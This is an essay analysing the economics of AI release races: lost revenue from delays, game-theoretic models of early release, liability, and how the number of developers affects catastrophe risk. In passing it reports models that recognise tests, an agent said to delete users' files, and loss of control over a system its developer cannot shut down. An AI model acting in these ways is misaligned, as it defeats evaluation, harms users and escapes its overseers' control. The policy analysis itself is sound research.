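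Growth of 47% rules out a mass departure of customers, but new and growing customers could have hidden a large one. Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% doesn't rule out a large departure either, even though the measure already counts customers who cut their spending or left, as The Indian Express explains. Suppose a group of customers spent $100 a month in September 2025 and $1,200 a month by June 2026. If they then moved a quarter of that spending to OpenAI over the summer, they would still spend $900, and Anthropic could still report 900%.

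The largest customers may have held back some spending. Based on figures from the research firm Sacra, the top five supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue. They had supplied about 25% over the first nine months, which implies a share of around 29% in the first half. These customers can best afford to run several models side by side. But their share would also have fallen if smaller customers were simply growing faster, and the top five still spent more dollars per quarter than before.

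A seller can also lose revenue from customers who stay, if they win lower prices by threatening to leave. Price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, if customers had used the models as much at the higher prices. Not all of the reduction was due to rivals, but OpenAI had cut prices sharply in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. On balance, the quarter's results look more like the effect of customers staying and bargaining than of customers leaving.

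### The price of six weeks

A hypothetical developer with the same revenue as Anthropic in that quarter, $16.96 billion, takes in about $7.7 billion every six weeks. It has a new model ready but delays the release by six weeks to run more tests. On the first day of the delay, a rival releases a better model than the developer's old one, and some customers immediately move their spending to the rival. Over the six weeks, the developer loses $77 million if 1% of its revenue moves, nearly $390 million if 5% moves, and about $1.5 billion if 20% moves.

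Those sums are the full loss only if every customer who left comes back when the new model goes on sale. The table shows the loss over a full year, including the six weeks, assuming revenue would otherwise have stayed level.

| Revenue that moves to the rival | All of it returns after six weeks | Half returns | None returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.08 billion | $0.37 billion | $0.67 billion |
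| 5% | $0.39 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 20% | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $13.4 billion |

Permanently losing 1% of revenue costs a developer more within a year than losing 5% for six weeks. A developer deciding whether to delay a release therefore needs to know how many customers would leave and, more importantly, how many of them would return.

The table shows lost revenue, but the effect on profit depends on whether the developer has spare computing capacity. If it has already paid for computers that would sit idle, it saves almost nothing when a customer leaves. If it is short of capacity, as Anthropic was, it can give the freed computers to customers who were waiting, and the delay may cost very little. Growth increases the loss, because a customer lost for good in a year when spending multiplies would have paid far more than its current bill. The developer also misses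 new customers who choose a supplier during those six weeks.

### Do short leads make waiting cheaper?

Suppose a model earns an extra $100 million for each week it is the best on sale, and rivals' release dates are fixed. If it would have led for a year, as GPT-4 did, a six-week delay costs the developer $600 million of a possible $5.2 billion. If it would have led for seven weeks, the same delay costs $600 million of a possible $700 million. With the shorter lead, the developer loses nearly all it hoped to gain from being ahead, and its managers will probably feel that they can't delay the release.

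A longer delay gives the opposite result. Waiting twenty weeks costs $2 billion when leads last a year, but at most $700 million when they last seven weeks, because the lead would have ended by then anyway. The developer has missed one lead but can try for the next, and if its customers move freely between sellers, they will come back when it succeeds.

If customers don't switch suppliers freely, a seven-week lead matters long after it ends. Customers who choose a supplier during that time build its model into their work, and many of them stay after a better one appears. A developer that misses its turn in the lead loses years of their spending, and frequent changes of lead give it more chances to lose customers this way. Short leads therefore strengthen the reason to hurry, unless the customers lost during a delay return, in which case they weaken it. Developers could use their billing records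 to check how much of the spending they lost when a rival released a better model had returned three months after they released their own.

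## When a developer releases before testing is finished

A developer with a finished model can release it before its rivals do, or test it for longer and perhaps avoid a disaster. Choi and colleagues modeled this choice as a game between two companies over two periods. In economics, a game is a list of what each player can do and what each earns from every combination of choices.

### The rules of the game

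Two companies have each finished a product, but neither knows whether its own is safe. Each can release its product in the first period, or test it during that period and decide in the second whether to release it. An unsafe product always causes a disaster in the period it is released. Everyone sees the disaster, the company withdraws the product, and no further harm follows.

Testing reveals less about a product's safety than releasing it does. All safe products pass the tests, but so do some unsafe ones. Suppose 30 out of 100 products are unsafe and tests catch 80% of those. Then 76 products pass, of which 6 are unsafe, so a product that has passed still has a 7.9% chance of being unsafe.

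The two companies' risks can be related because developers use similar methods. At one extreme, the products are either both safe or both unsafe. At the other extreme, a disaster with one product is no evidence of whether the other product is safe.

After a disaster, the seller pays for part of the harm, called its liability. The rest, called external harm, falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Lastly, a company that releases first, and whose product turns out to be safe, keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues point out that, besides having the usual first-mover advantages, the early product has by then proved safe in use, whereas the late one has usually only passed tests. So part of the advantage may be a reward for safety.

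### Two companies that would both rather wait

Suppose that testing is perfect and that the two products are either both safe, with probability 0.7, or both unsafe. A company that releases early earns 20 if the product is safe and pays 60 if it isn't, so on average it loses 4 (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4). In the later period, a safe product earns each company 50 if they released at the same time. If one released first, it earns 50 + *d* and the other earns 50 − *d*. An unsafe product earns nothing later, because by then either the tests or a disaster has shown that it is unsafe.

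If both companies wait, each can expect a profit of 0.7 × 50 = 35. A company that releases early while its rival waits can expect −4 + 0.7 × (50 + *d*) = 31 + 0.7*d*, which is more than 35 when *d* is above about 5.7. The table gives one company's expected profit when *d* is 10.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 35 | 28 |
| Company releases early | 38 | 31 |

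Whatever the rival does, the company gains 3 by releasing early. The rival faces the same figures, so both release early and get 31 each, although they would have got 35 each if both had waited. This happens even though neither company has misjudged the risk or ignored its own liability. It is a race to the bottom, in which each company takes less care than all of them would choose together.

A *d* of 5.7 gives the early company just under 56% of later profits. This small advantage is enough because the later market is worth 100 in total and the early loss is only 4. In their general analysis, Choi and colleagues give the two periods equal weight and assume that a disaster costs the company as much as a safe product earns. Under those assumptions, if the product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, a race like the one in the table can occur only if the early seller keeps more than 75% of the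 later market. The danger of a race therefore depends heavily on how much later business an early release secures, and the evidence on whether AI customers stay is mixed.

#### Fear of missing out

In the table, two companies that both release early lose 4 each. Choi and colleagues get a different kind of race by assuming instead that the two companies split the early market and therefore the loss, so each loses 2 and ends up with 33.

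When *d* is 5, the early seller gets 55% of the later market. A company that releases early alone can expect 34.5, less than the 35 it gets if both wait, so neither has a reason to go first. But if its rival releases early, a company can expect 31.5 from waiting and 33 from releasing early too. Each company therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. For any *d* between about 2.9 and 5.7, both waiting and both releasing early can persist, and the companies may end up releasing early, the worse outcome for them, only because each fears the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

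A false rumour that a rival is about to release could set off such a race. A believable promise to wait could prevent the race, but not when *d* is 10, because each company would then gain by releasing early even if it was sure the other would wait.

The companies in this game compete only once. Real developers release new models every few months, so a company might delay a release if it expected its rival to respond to an early one by releasing early next time. The game also treats each product's level of safety as fixed, but a developer in a hurry can cut safety research as well as testing. Choi and colleagues leave that choice to future work.

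### Letting the rival find the danger

With perfect testing, a company has no reason to wait and learn from its rival's release. Now suppose tests catch 97% of unsafe products and *d* is only 1. An unsafe product that passes its tests goes on sale in the later market, which is five times as large as the early one, so the disaster costs 300 instead of 60. If both companies sell the unsafe product, they share that cost.

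If both companies wait, each can expect about 32.3, which is the earlier 35 minus 2.7 for disasters that the tests fail to prevent. A company that releases early alone can expect only 31.7, so neither does. But if one did, its rival would learn for certain whether the shared design was safe and could then expect 34.3. Together they would earn 66, instead of about 64.7 when both wait. Unlike in a race, each company waits for the other to take the risk, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

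With these numbers, an early release would leave the companies jointly better off unless tests catch about 98% of unsafe products, because the early market serves as a trial in which a disaster is a fifth as damaging as it would be later. If tests catch less than about 96%, one company releases first on its own initiative and the other follows after seeing the result.

Better tests can lead to more races to release. While tests are poor, an early release may be the most sensible way for both companies to learn, so competition isn't pushing them into anything they would jointly reject. Once tests are good enough that the companies would be better off if both waited, competition can stop them from waiting. It is doubtful that AI tests are that good, especially if models such as Mythos 5.2 can recognise them.

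Outsiders would find this kind of free-riding hard to spot, since a developer waiting to see what goes wrong with a rival's product looks much like one that is still testing. OpenAI's release of o1 showed rivals what worked, but a developer that wanted to learn about dangers from a rival's release would also need the rival to disclose them.

#### When the products are alike

Similar technologies encourage waiting by making it easier to learn from a rival's disaster, but they can also make a race more likely. If testing is again perfect but each product is safe or unsafe independently of the other, both are safe with probability 0.49 instead of 0.7. A head start is worth something only if the rival also has a safe product to sell, because otherwise the company gets the whole later market anyway. *d* must therefore exceed about 8.2, instead of 5.7, to make an early release worthwhile.

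The tests determine which effect matters more. When a company learns more from them than it would from its rival's experience, it gains little by waiting to learn from the rival, and similarity mainly strengthens the race. When the rival's experience is more informative, similarity gives a company more reason to go second. Companies with unrelated products can also gain by going second if they expect the rival's product to fail and leave them the market.

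Choi and colleagues support their assumption of similar risks by noting that most language systems now derive from a small number of underlying models. That describes the many companies that build on those models better than it describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which each train their own. The three could still share a flaw caused by common training methods, but a disaster at one of them wouldn't prove that the others' products were unsafe.

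### How much of the harm should the seller pay for?

Suppose a disaster does harm worth 120 and the company pays 60 of it. Making the company pay the full 120 could make it too cautious, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safe product. Say that an early release, if the product is safe, gains customers 20 on top of the company's 20. For a product with an 80% chance of being safe, early release is then worth 8 to society (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 120). With full liability, the company would expect to lose 8 and would hold the product back, whereas with liability of 60 it would expect to gain 4 and would release it.

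Choi and colleagues derive the general rule. If *D* is the total harm and *C* is the customers' gain for each unit of the company's profit, the liability that aligns the company's interest with society's is

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

In the example, *C* is 1, so the company should pay half. When the product is 70% likely to be safe, early release then costs society 8 on average and the company 4. Every amount in the company's calculation is half of society's, so the company makes the choice that is best for both.

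This works for a company without rivals, or for two that decide together, but it doesn't stop a race. The companies in the table had this liability and still released early. With *d* at 10, liability would have to rise above 70 before a company preferred to wait when its rival was also waiting, and above about 93 to rule out a race driven by fear. At that level, companies would also hold back some products that society would be better off having. Choi and colleagues therefore also want governments to weaken first-mover advantages and encourage more varied technologies, and they see a case for direct rules, such as the EU's AI Act, where these measures aren't enough.

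If liability in the same example is below about 47, early release is profitable even for a company with no rival. A race therefore arises only when a developer expects to pay enough for a disaster to make early release unprofitable without a rival, but not enough to outweigh the benefit of a head start. Suppose that releasing six weeks sooner would bring in an extra $390 million in profit and carry a 1% chance of disaster. The early release would lose money on average only if the developer expected a disaster to cost it more than about $39 billion in damages and lost business. A developer that expects to pay less would release early even without a competitor, and the main problem is its low liability. Competition can still matter by making the extra profit larger.

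### What a withdrawal can stop

In the game, a company can withdraw an unsafe product and so limit the harm to the first period. Choi and colleagues call such harm reversible, a term they take from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. It means that the damage stops growing, not that anyone can undo it. If GPT-5.6 deleted files, as some users say, that harm is reversible in this sense even if nobody can recover the files.

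A company that sells an AI service can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But withdrawal would affect some harms much more than others, and the game doesn't distinguish between them.

| Harm | What stops when the service does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or biased answers | New errors | Effects of decisions based on old ones |
| Fake content | New fakes from that service | Circulation of existing ones |
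| Cyberattacks | The service's help with new attacks | Use of stolen data and of attack code already written |
| Biological attack | Further advice | Use of what the attacker has learned, and any outbreak |
| A flaw in a system that many firms rely on | Failures caused by the flaw | Disruption from losing the service |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Possibly nothing | Actions of a system that its developer can't shut down |

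Wrong answers and lost files fit the assumption best, if somebody notices them. In the game a disaster is visible at once, but a bank could use a biased model in its loan checks for years before anyone compared the results. Biological attacks and loss of control hardly fit the assumption. Cyberattacks partly fit it, because withdrawing the service protects future victims but not the companies whose systems the attackers have already entered.

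Harm that continues after a company withdraws its system makes early release much worse for society, but it doesn't necessarily slow companies down. Suppose an unsafe early release eventually causes harm of 360 instead of 60. If the company must pay for all of it, early release loses 94 on average, and no first-mover advantage in the example could make up for that. If the company still pays only 60 and other people bear the remaining 300, its calculation doesn't change, and companies keep racing to release first. A company may be unable to pay for the largest harms in full, because it can't pay more than it owns.

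Choi and colleagues propose, as one remedy, public support for open-weight models, which give customers a cheaper alternative and so reduce the advantage of selling early. But because nobody can recall open weights, this would weaken the race while making some of the resulting harm irreversible.

#### Learning from real use

Some economists think that caution before release can have disadvantages. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, society should generally adopt AI sooner, so that people can discover the harms and respond. The argument is stronger if adoption can be reversed. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that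 are hard to assess before release.

The argument is persuasive for those examples, because no laboratory test could show what happens when millions of pupils have a chatbot. Even so, a school that later bans the chatbot can't restore the years of writing practice its pupils missed. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because testers can try them out with a model before its release, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6.

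In the game, if tests catch only half of unsafe products and the later period counts twice as much as the early one, a larger potential disaster makes early release *better* for society. A disaster in the early period does less damage than the same disaster later, and it exposes the danger while there is still time to act. This result holds only if the harm can be stopped.

Society can also learn from use without exposing everyone at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that when people can learn about the risks over time, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. A developer can do something similar by giving a few users access first, an option that the companies in the game don't have. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer whose product helps both those who repair software flaws and those who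 exploit them. Defenders need longer than attackers because they must build a repair, test it and wait for users to install it. In the paper's calculations, both the defenders and the developer do best when defenders get access before attackers. However, the paper's capability figures come from questioning language models, and its developer has no rival. If a competitor put an equally capable model on general sale, attackers could use that one and defenders would lose their head start.

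### A disaster that hits both companies

In Choi and colleagues' game, a company that stays out of the early market isn't harmed by its rival's disaster. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a disaster so large that it harms both competitors, whichever of them caused it. The competitors are racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, and the first to release it gets nearly all the gains.

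Suppose that success is worth 100 and has a probability of 0.7, that a release costs 10, and that each competitor loses 500 if it fails. A developer that releases can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 − 10 = −90. One that doesn't can expect −0.3 × 500 = −150, because it faces the same risk of failure and has no chance of success. Releasing first is better by 60, and would still be better by 60 if the loss from failure were 5,000, because that loss appears in both sums and cancels out. Tan concludes that competition forces rational players to release even when they expect to lose by it, and that a greater danger doesn't deter them.

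The arithmetic is right, but the comparison assumes that the rival will release if the company doesn't. If both wait, there is no disaster and each gets 0, far better than −90. A company that expects its rival to wait should wait too, as in the race driven by fear of missing out. Tan acknowledges a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint can be stable, and replies that his model describes a race already under way, where each side takes the other's release for granted. That may be true of some races, but he assumes it rather than deriving it.

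His treatment of trust is more useful. Suppose the company believes that its rival's product has only a 0.5 chance of being safe, against 0.7 for its own. Its expected payoff from letting the rival go first is now −250, so its gain from releasing first rises from 60 to 160. The gain added by distrust grows with the size of the disaster. A developer that is sincerely worried about safety, and sure that its rival will release, may therefore hurry more than one that is not.

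For the AI services now on sale, the company that comes second also loses much less than Tan assumes, because leads have been short and many customers use more than one seller. If the second company kept 45% of the market in this example and both products were equally safe, following would be better by 3 than leading, even for a company certain that its rival was about to release.

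## Does a larger number of rivals lower safety?

The game of early and late release had two companies. Many people think that a third, fourth or fifth would make matters worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Being first is worth much more than being second.
2. Speed and safety draw on the same staff, chips and money.
3. Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people other than its maker.
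4. No company can bind its rivals to go slowly.

If all four are true, a company that slows down to be safe gives up a large prize, mostly for the benefit of others, and can't count on its rivals to slow down too. Each additional rival also makes it less likely that a careful company will finish first. A small example shows how much the number of rivals might matter.

### A contest with one winner

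Suppose *n* companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each splits its budget between speed, *s*, and safety, 1 − *s*. A company's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the sum of everyone's speeds. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability *s*, in which case the prize pays nothing. If the other companies' speeds add up to *O*, a company can expect to earn

100 × *s*/(*s* + *O*) × (1 − *s*).

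More speed raises the chance of winning but lowers the chance that the prize pays. The best compromise is where (1 − 2*s*)(*s* + *O*) = *s*(1 − *s*). Since the companies are alike, they all end up at the same speed, so *O* = (*n* − 1)*s*, and the equation becomes

*s* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1).

Two companies therefore put 33% of their budgets into speed, three put in 40% and five put in 44%. The share never passes 50%. With very many rivals, a company's own speed hardly changes the total, so the company maximises *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is one half.

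Most of the added risk comes from the first rival. A company with no rivals wins at any speed and can spend almost everything on safety, whereas going from five companies to fifty adds only about 5 percentage points of risk. If all the companies slowed down equally, their chances of winning would stay the same and the prize would be more likely to pay out. Two companies that could agree to do this would each have an expected payoff of nearly 50 instead of 33. The contest makes slowing down look better than it is, because no company in it loses anything from delay alone.

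### Is being first worth so much more?

A contest in which only the winner earns anything may be the wrong model for AI services, because leads have been short and several companies can win customers at the same time.

Suppose instead that every company sells its system and loses its sales only if its own system causes a disaster. Speed decides who gets a share *q* of the market, and the companies split the rest equally. Each then chooses

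*s* = *q*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + *q*(*n* − 1)).

If *q* is one tenth, each company chooses a speed of about 5% when there are two companies and about 7% when there are five, far below the 44% in the contest for a single prize. However, all five companies release a system, whereas only the winner does in the single-prize contest. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 9% with two companies and 32% with five. In a market like this, extra sellers add risk mainly by putting more systems into use, even though each company is fairly careful.

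People who fear a race usually reply that they have a later prize in mind, because a company might build AI that improves itself so quickly that no rival can catch up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that one should assume the companies' leaders believe something like this. The belief is enough to make them hurry, even if it is mistaken. No developer has gained a permanent lead so far, which is some evidence against the belief but doesn't rule out a decisive lead later.

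The value of a small lead also matters in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. Races in this model are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

### Does safety cost speed?

The formal argument about AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar set-up. Each company's capability is how fast it could develop a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. Precautions slow it down. The fastest company wins, and if it was careless, its system may cause a disaster. Each company is tempted to cut precautions to improve its chance of winning, which tempts its rivals to cut theirs.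 The temptation is weaker if companies can be very capable, because each then needs to give up only a small part of its speed to be safe.

Safety work probably doesn't always slow developers down. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so a developer that prevents this makes its product both safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* concedes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, and that fierce competition should lead companies to do considerable work to prevent many kinds of accident. But it argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and points to reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers have less reason to pay for research on rare catastrophes, because they would see no difference in the product until one happened. Safety is therefore more likely to conflict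 with speed when the work addresses rare catastrophes than when it prevents accidents that customers would notice.

The effect of more rivals also depends on how many resources each company has. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the same total resources are spread over more companies, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once a company reaches it. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety.

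### A disaster that also hurts the company

A company has its own reasons to avoid a disaster that would destroy its business. In the contest above, a losing company doesn't care whether the winner's system is safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called this attitude enmity. A company with little enmity would much rather see a rival win safely than see a disaster.

If every company in the contest loses 100 when a disaster happens, whoever causes it, the equilibrium speed becomes (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1).

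| Companies | Chance of disaster if it only cancels the prize | Chance of disaster if it also costs every company 100 | What each company can expect in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 47% | 31% | −24 |

The companies are more careful when they share in the harm, but adding rivals still raises the risk because each company counts its own loss of 100 and ignores both the same loss to each of the others and any harm to the public.

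With more than three companies, every company expects to lose by racing, but none gains by leaving. If one of five companies stopped, the other four would slow down slightly, to 27%. The company that left would expect to lose 27 through their disasters, compared with 14 if it stayed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size in their own model, above which companies race even though they expect to lose, while in smaller markets they expect to gain from reaching AGI. Wioletta Dziuda gave the same reason as Tan to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, which is that a catastrophe affects a company whether or not it takes part. The critical number of three applies only to the invented contest and can't be used to estimate how many AI developers would be too many.

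The same reasoning could explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in faster development. A company may benefit from a rule that slows everyone even when it wouldn't benefit from slowing down on its own.

Liability would make companies take more of the potential harm into account. Tan argues that well-designed private liability can discourage unsafe release even when the worst possible outcome is human extinction, after which nobody could sue. When a developer releases a system, it doesn't know how a failure would turn out. A flaw that could kill everyone could also cause a smaller disaster, for which the company would have to pay. Fear of having to pay for the smaller disaster may therefore prevent the larger one too. This works only if the smaller disaster seems likely enough, and the company is rich enough, for the payment to affect its decision.

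### Restraint without an agreement

A company that can't bind its rivals may still influence them. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two companies whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Each advance risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company can stop developing its technology at any time and keep earning from what it has built, but it can't start again.

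If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. The argument also works with more than two companies. Rivals go at least as far as a monopolist would, because competition gives them at least as much reason to continue. In one example, better technology lowers production costs and the companies compete for ordinary customers. The monopolist stops at a technology level of 0.51 and the rivals at 0.59 at most. With the risk assumed there, the chance of disaster before they stop is 23% for the monopolist and at most 25% for the rivals, so competition adds very little risk.

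If companies are slow to notice when a rival stops, a company that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the risk continues because the rival is still advancing. If detection is slow enough, both companies may continue forever, which would make a disaster certain.

Companies can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate and that disaster is a risk only while the leading company is ahead of that knowledge. Suppose that racing, compared with keeping to the pace of safety knowledge, adds 10 percentage points a year to a company's profit growth, and that a rival's racing takes away 5. If both race, each gains 5 points. When the yearly risk of disaster from racing is below 5%, they can't sustain a safe pace. Above 10%, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while even if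 its rival keeps racing, so constant full-speed racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier, which is the opposite of what Tan concluded. But this requires the companies to know how great the danger is. If the true risk is 12% a year and a company's managers believe it is 3%, they will race.

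#### What rivals can't see

Developers use models internally before they sell them, so a rival may be further ahead than its products suggest. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a delay between development and release. A company that exceeds the safe pace can then build up a lead before anyone notices, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. In the middle range of risk, this makes restraint harder to sustain, and beyond a certain delay the companies can no longer keep to a safe pace. The delay doesn't matter when the risk is high enough to sustain restraint regardless, or too low to sustain it at all.

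More openness might therefore help, depending on what the companies learn. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. Proof that a rival has slowed down is reassuring, but news of its latest model may not be.

### How much of the danger comes from competition?

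Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how the number of rivals affects safety during a future period that begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, each developer chooses how much of its computing to use for making its AI more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety research. At the end, every developer keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A catastrophe at any developer leaves all of them with nothing.

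Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer would accept it. If *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of the industry's final value, the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three developers, each would accept a delay only if it reduced the risk by about 8.3% per month, measured as cumulative hazard (the risk added up over time). Of this, 0.25 points reflect ordinary impatience, 0.5 arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and 7.5 come from the hope of taking the prize from the others. If all three followed a common rule chosen for their joint profit, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

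| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan separates the effect of the contest from the effect of developers ignoring some of the danger they create. If he removes the contest first, by awarding the prize by lottery, the chance of catastrophe with three developers falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. Averaged over both orders, removing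 the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement.

These figures are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for prediction. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research, and makes the contest strong enough to produce that result, so the contest's large role is partly a result of his assumptions.

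The effect of extra developers also depends on the assumption that total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own danger, each may spend less on capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rises with the number of developers in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

He also finds that if every developer had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only to 54%, because the developers would use some of the added safety to go faster. If only one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

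#### Which competition do the models describe?

| Model | What the rivals compete for | Who can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Customers | Both companies |
| Fudenberg and Koh, both models | Continuing profits, which fall as the rival advances | Both companies |
| Gan | A prize for leadership, on top of a business that each developer keeps | All of them if there is no catastrophe, but the winner most |
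| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Building the first transformative AI | Mainly the winner |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Reaching AGI first | Mainly the winner |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Victory through a military technology | Mainly the winner |

Gan and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both find that danger rises with the number of rivals, in models that give one winner a large prize. The models closest to today's AI services include only two companies in their main analysis. None of these models shows that a sixth seller of AI services would make the other five less careful.

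### An experiment with a small prize

Few experiments have tested how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one completed by 340 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. They played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid slightly more. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

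A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. One Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and even in the 90% group it carried only a 10% chance of losing the winnings.

After the first round, the average player chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose it less often at 90%. In the 10% group, the average player chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation higher. But the researchers added that group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for such characteristics.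 Players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had just chosen it. Players may have been imitating their rivals or defending themselves, or some pairs may have been more reckless than others. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

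The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. In a simpler version that ignored such combinations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

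These results are hard to apply to companies. Each player decided alone, for a bonus of at most £5, with no board, lawyers or safety staff, and had much less reason to work out the odds than a company with billions at stake. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out harm to others. Every player had one rival, so the experiment can't show whether more rivals lead to more risk. A better test would compare games with one, two, three and five players, and have a team make each player's decisions.

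### Would fewer developers be safer?

If more rivals make a race more dangerous, governments might limit the number of developers or allow them to merge. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a good policy might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

Merging some of the developers would probably reduce the danger much less than merging all of them. A government that stopped at two or three would concentrate the industry but leave most of the danger in place. In the contest for a single prize, going from five companies to two lowers the chance of disaster from 44% to 33%, and merging the last two brings it close to zero. In Gan's calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, compared with 6% under a common rule.

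A monopoly can also be unsafe. In the example with ordinary customers, the monopolist's chance of disaster was 23%, only slightly lower than the rivals' 25%. As with early release, a monopolist can be careless even without rivals if it expects to pay for only a small part of the harm. Its customers also couldn't move to a more careful seller, and one flaw could affect all of them.

A merged company might also develop AI faster. Rivals train similar models separately, each with its own chips and staff, while a single company could use all of these to train one larger model. If the American developers merged, the new company would still compete with foreign rivals such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and with downloadable models that are not far behind.

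There is also a political danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* reports the fear that a company with a decisive lead in AI could turn its economic dominance into political control. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies. Limiting the number of developers seems especially open to that criticism, since it would directly benefit the companies already in the market. A government would also find it hard to break up a monopoly it had come to depend on.

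Other remedies would reduce the reward for being first without changing the number of developers. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He concedes that in practice developers would publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Publishing dangerous capabilities could also help people misuse them, a risk his model doesn't include.

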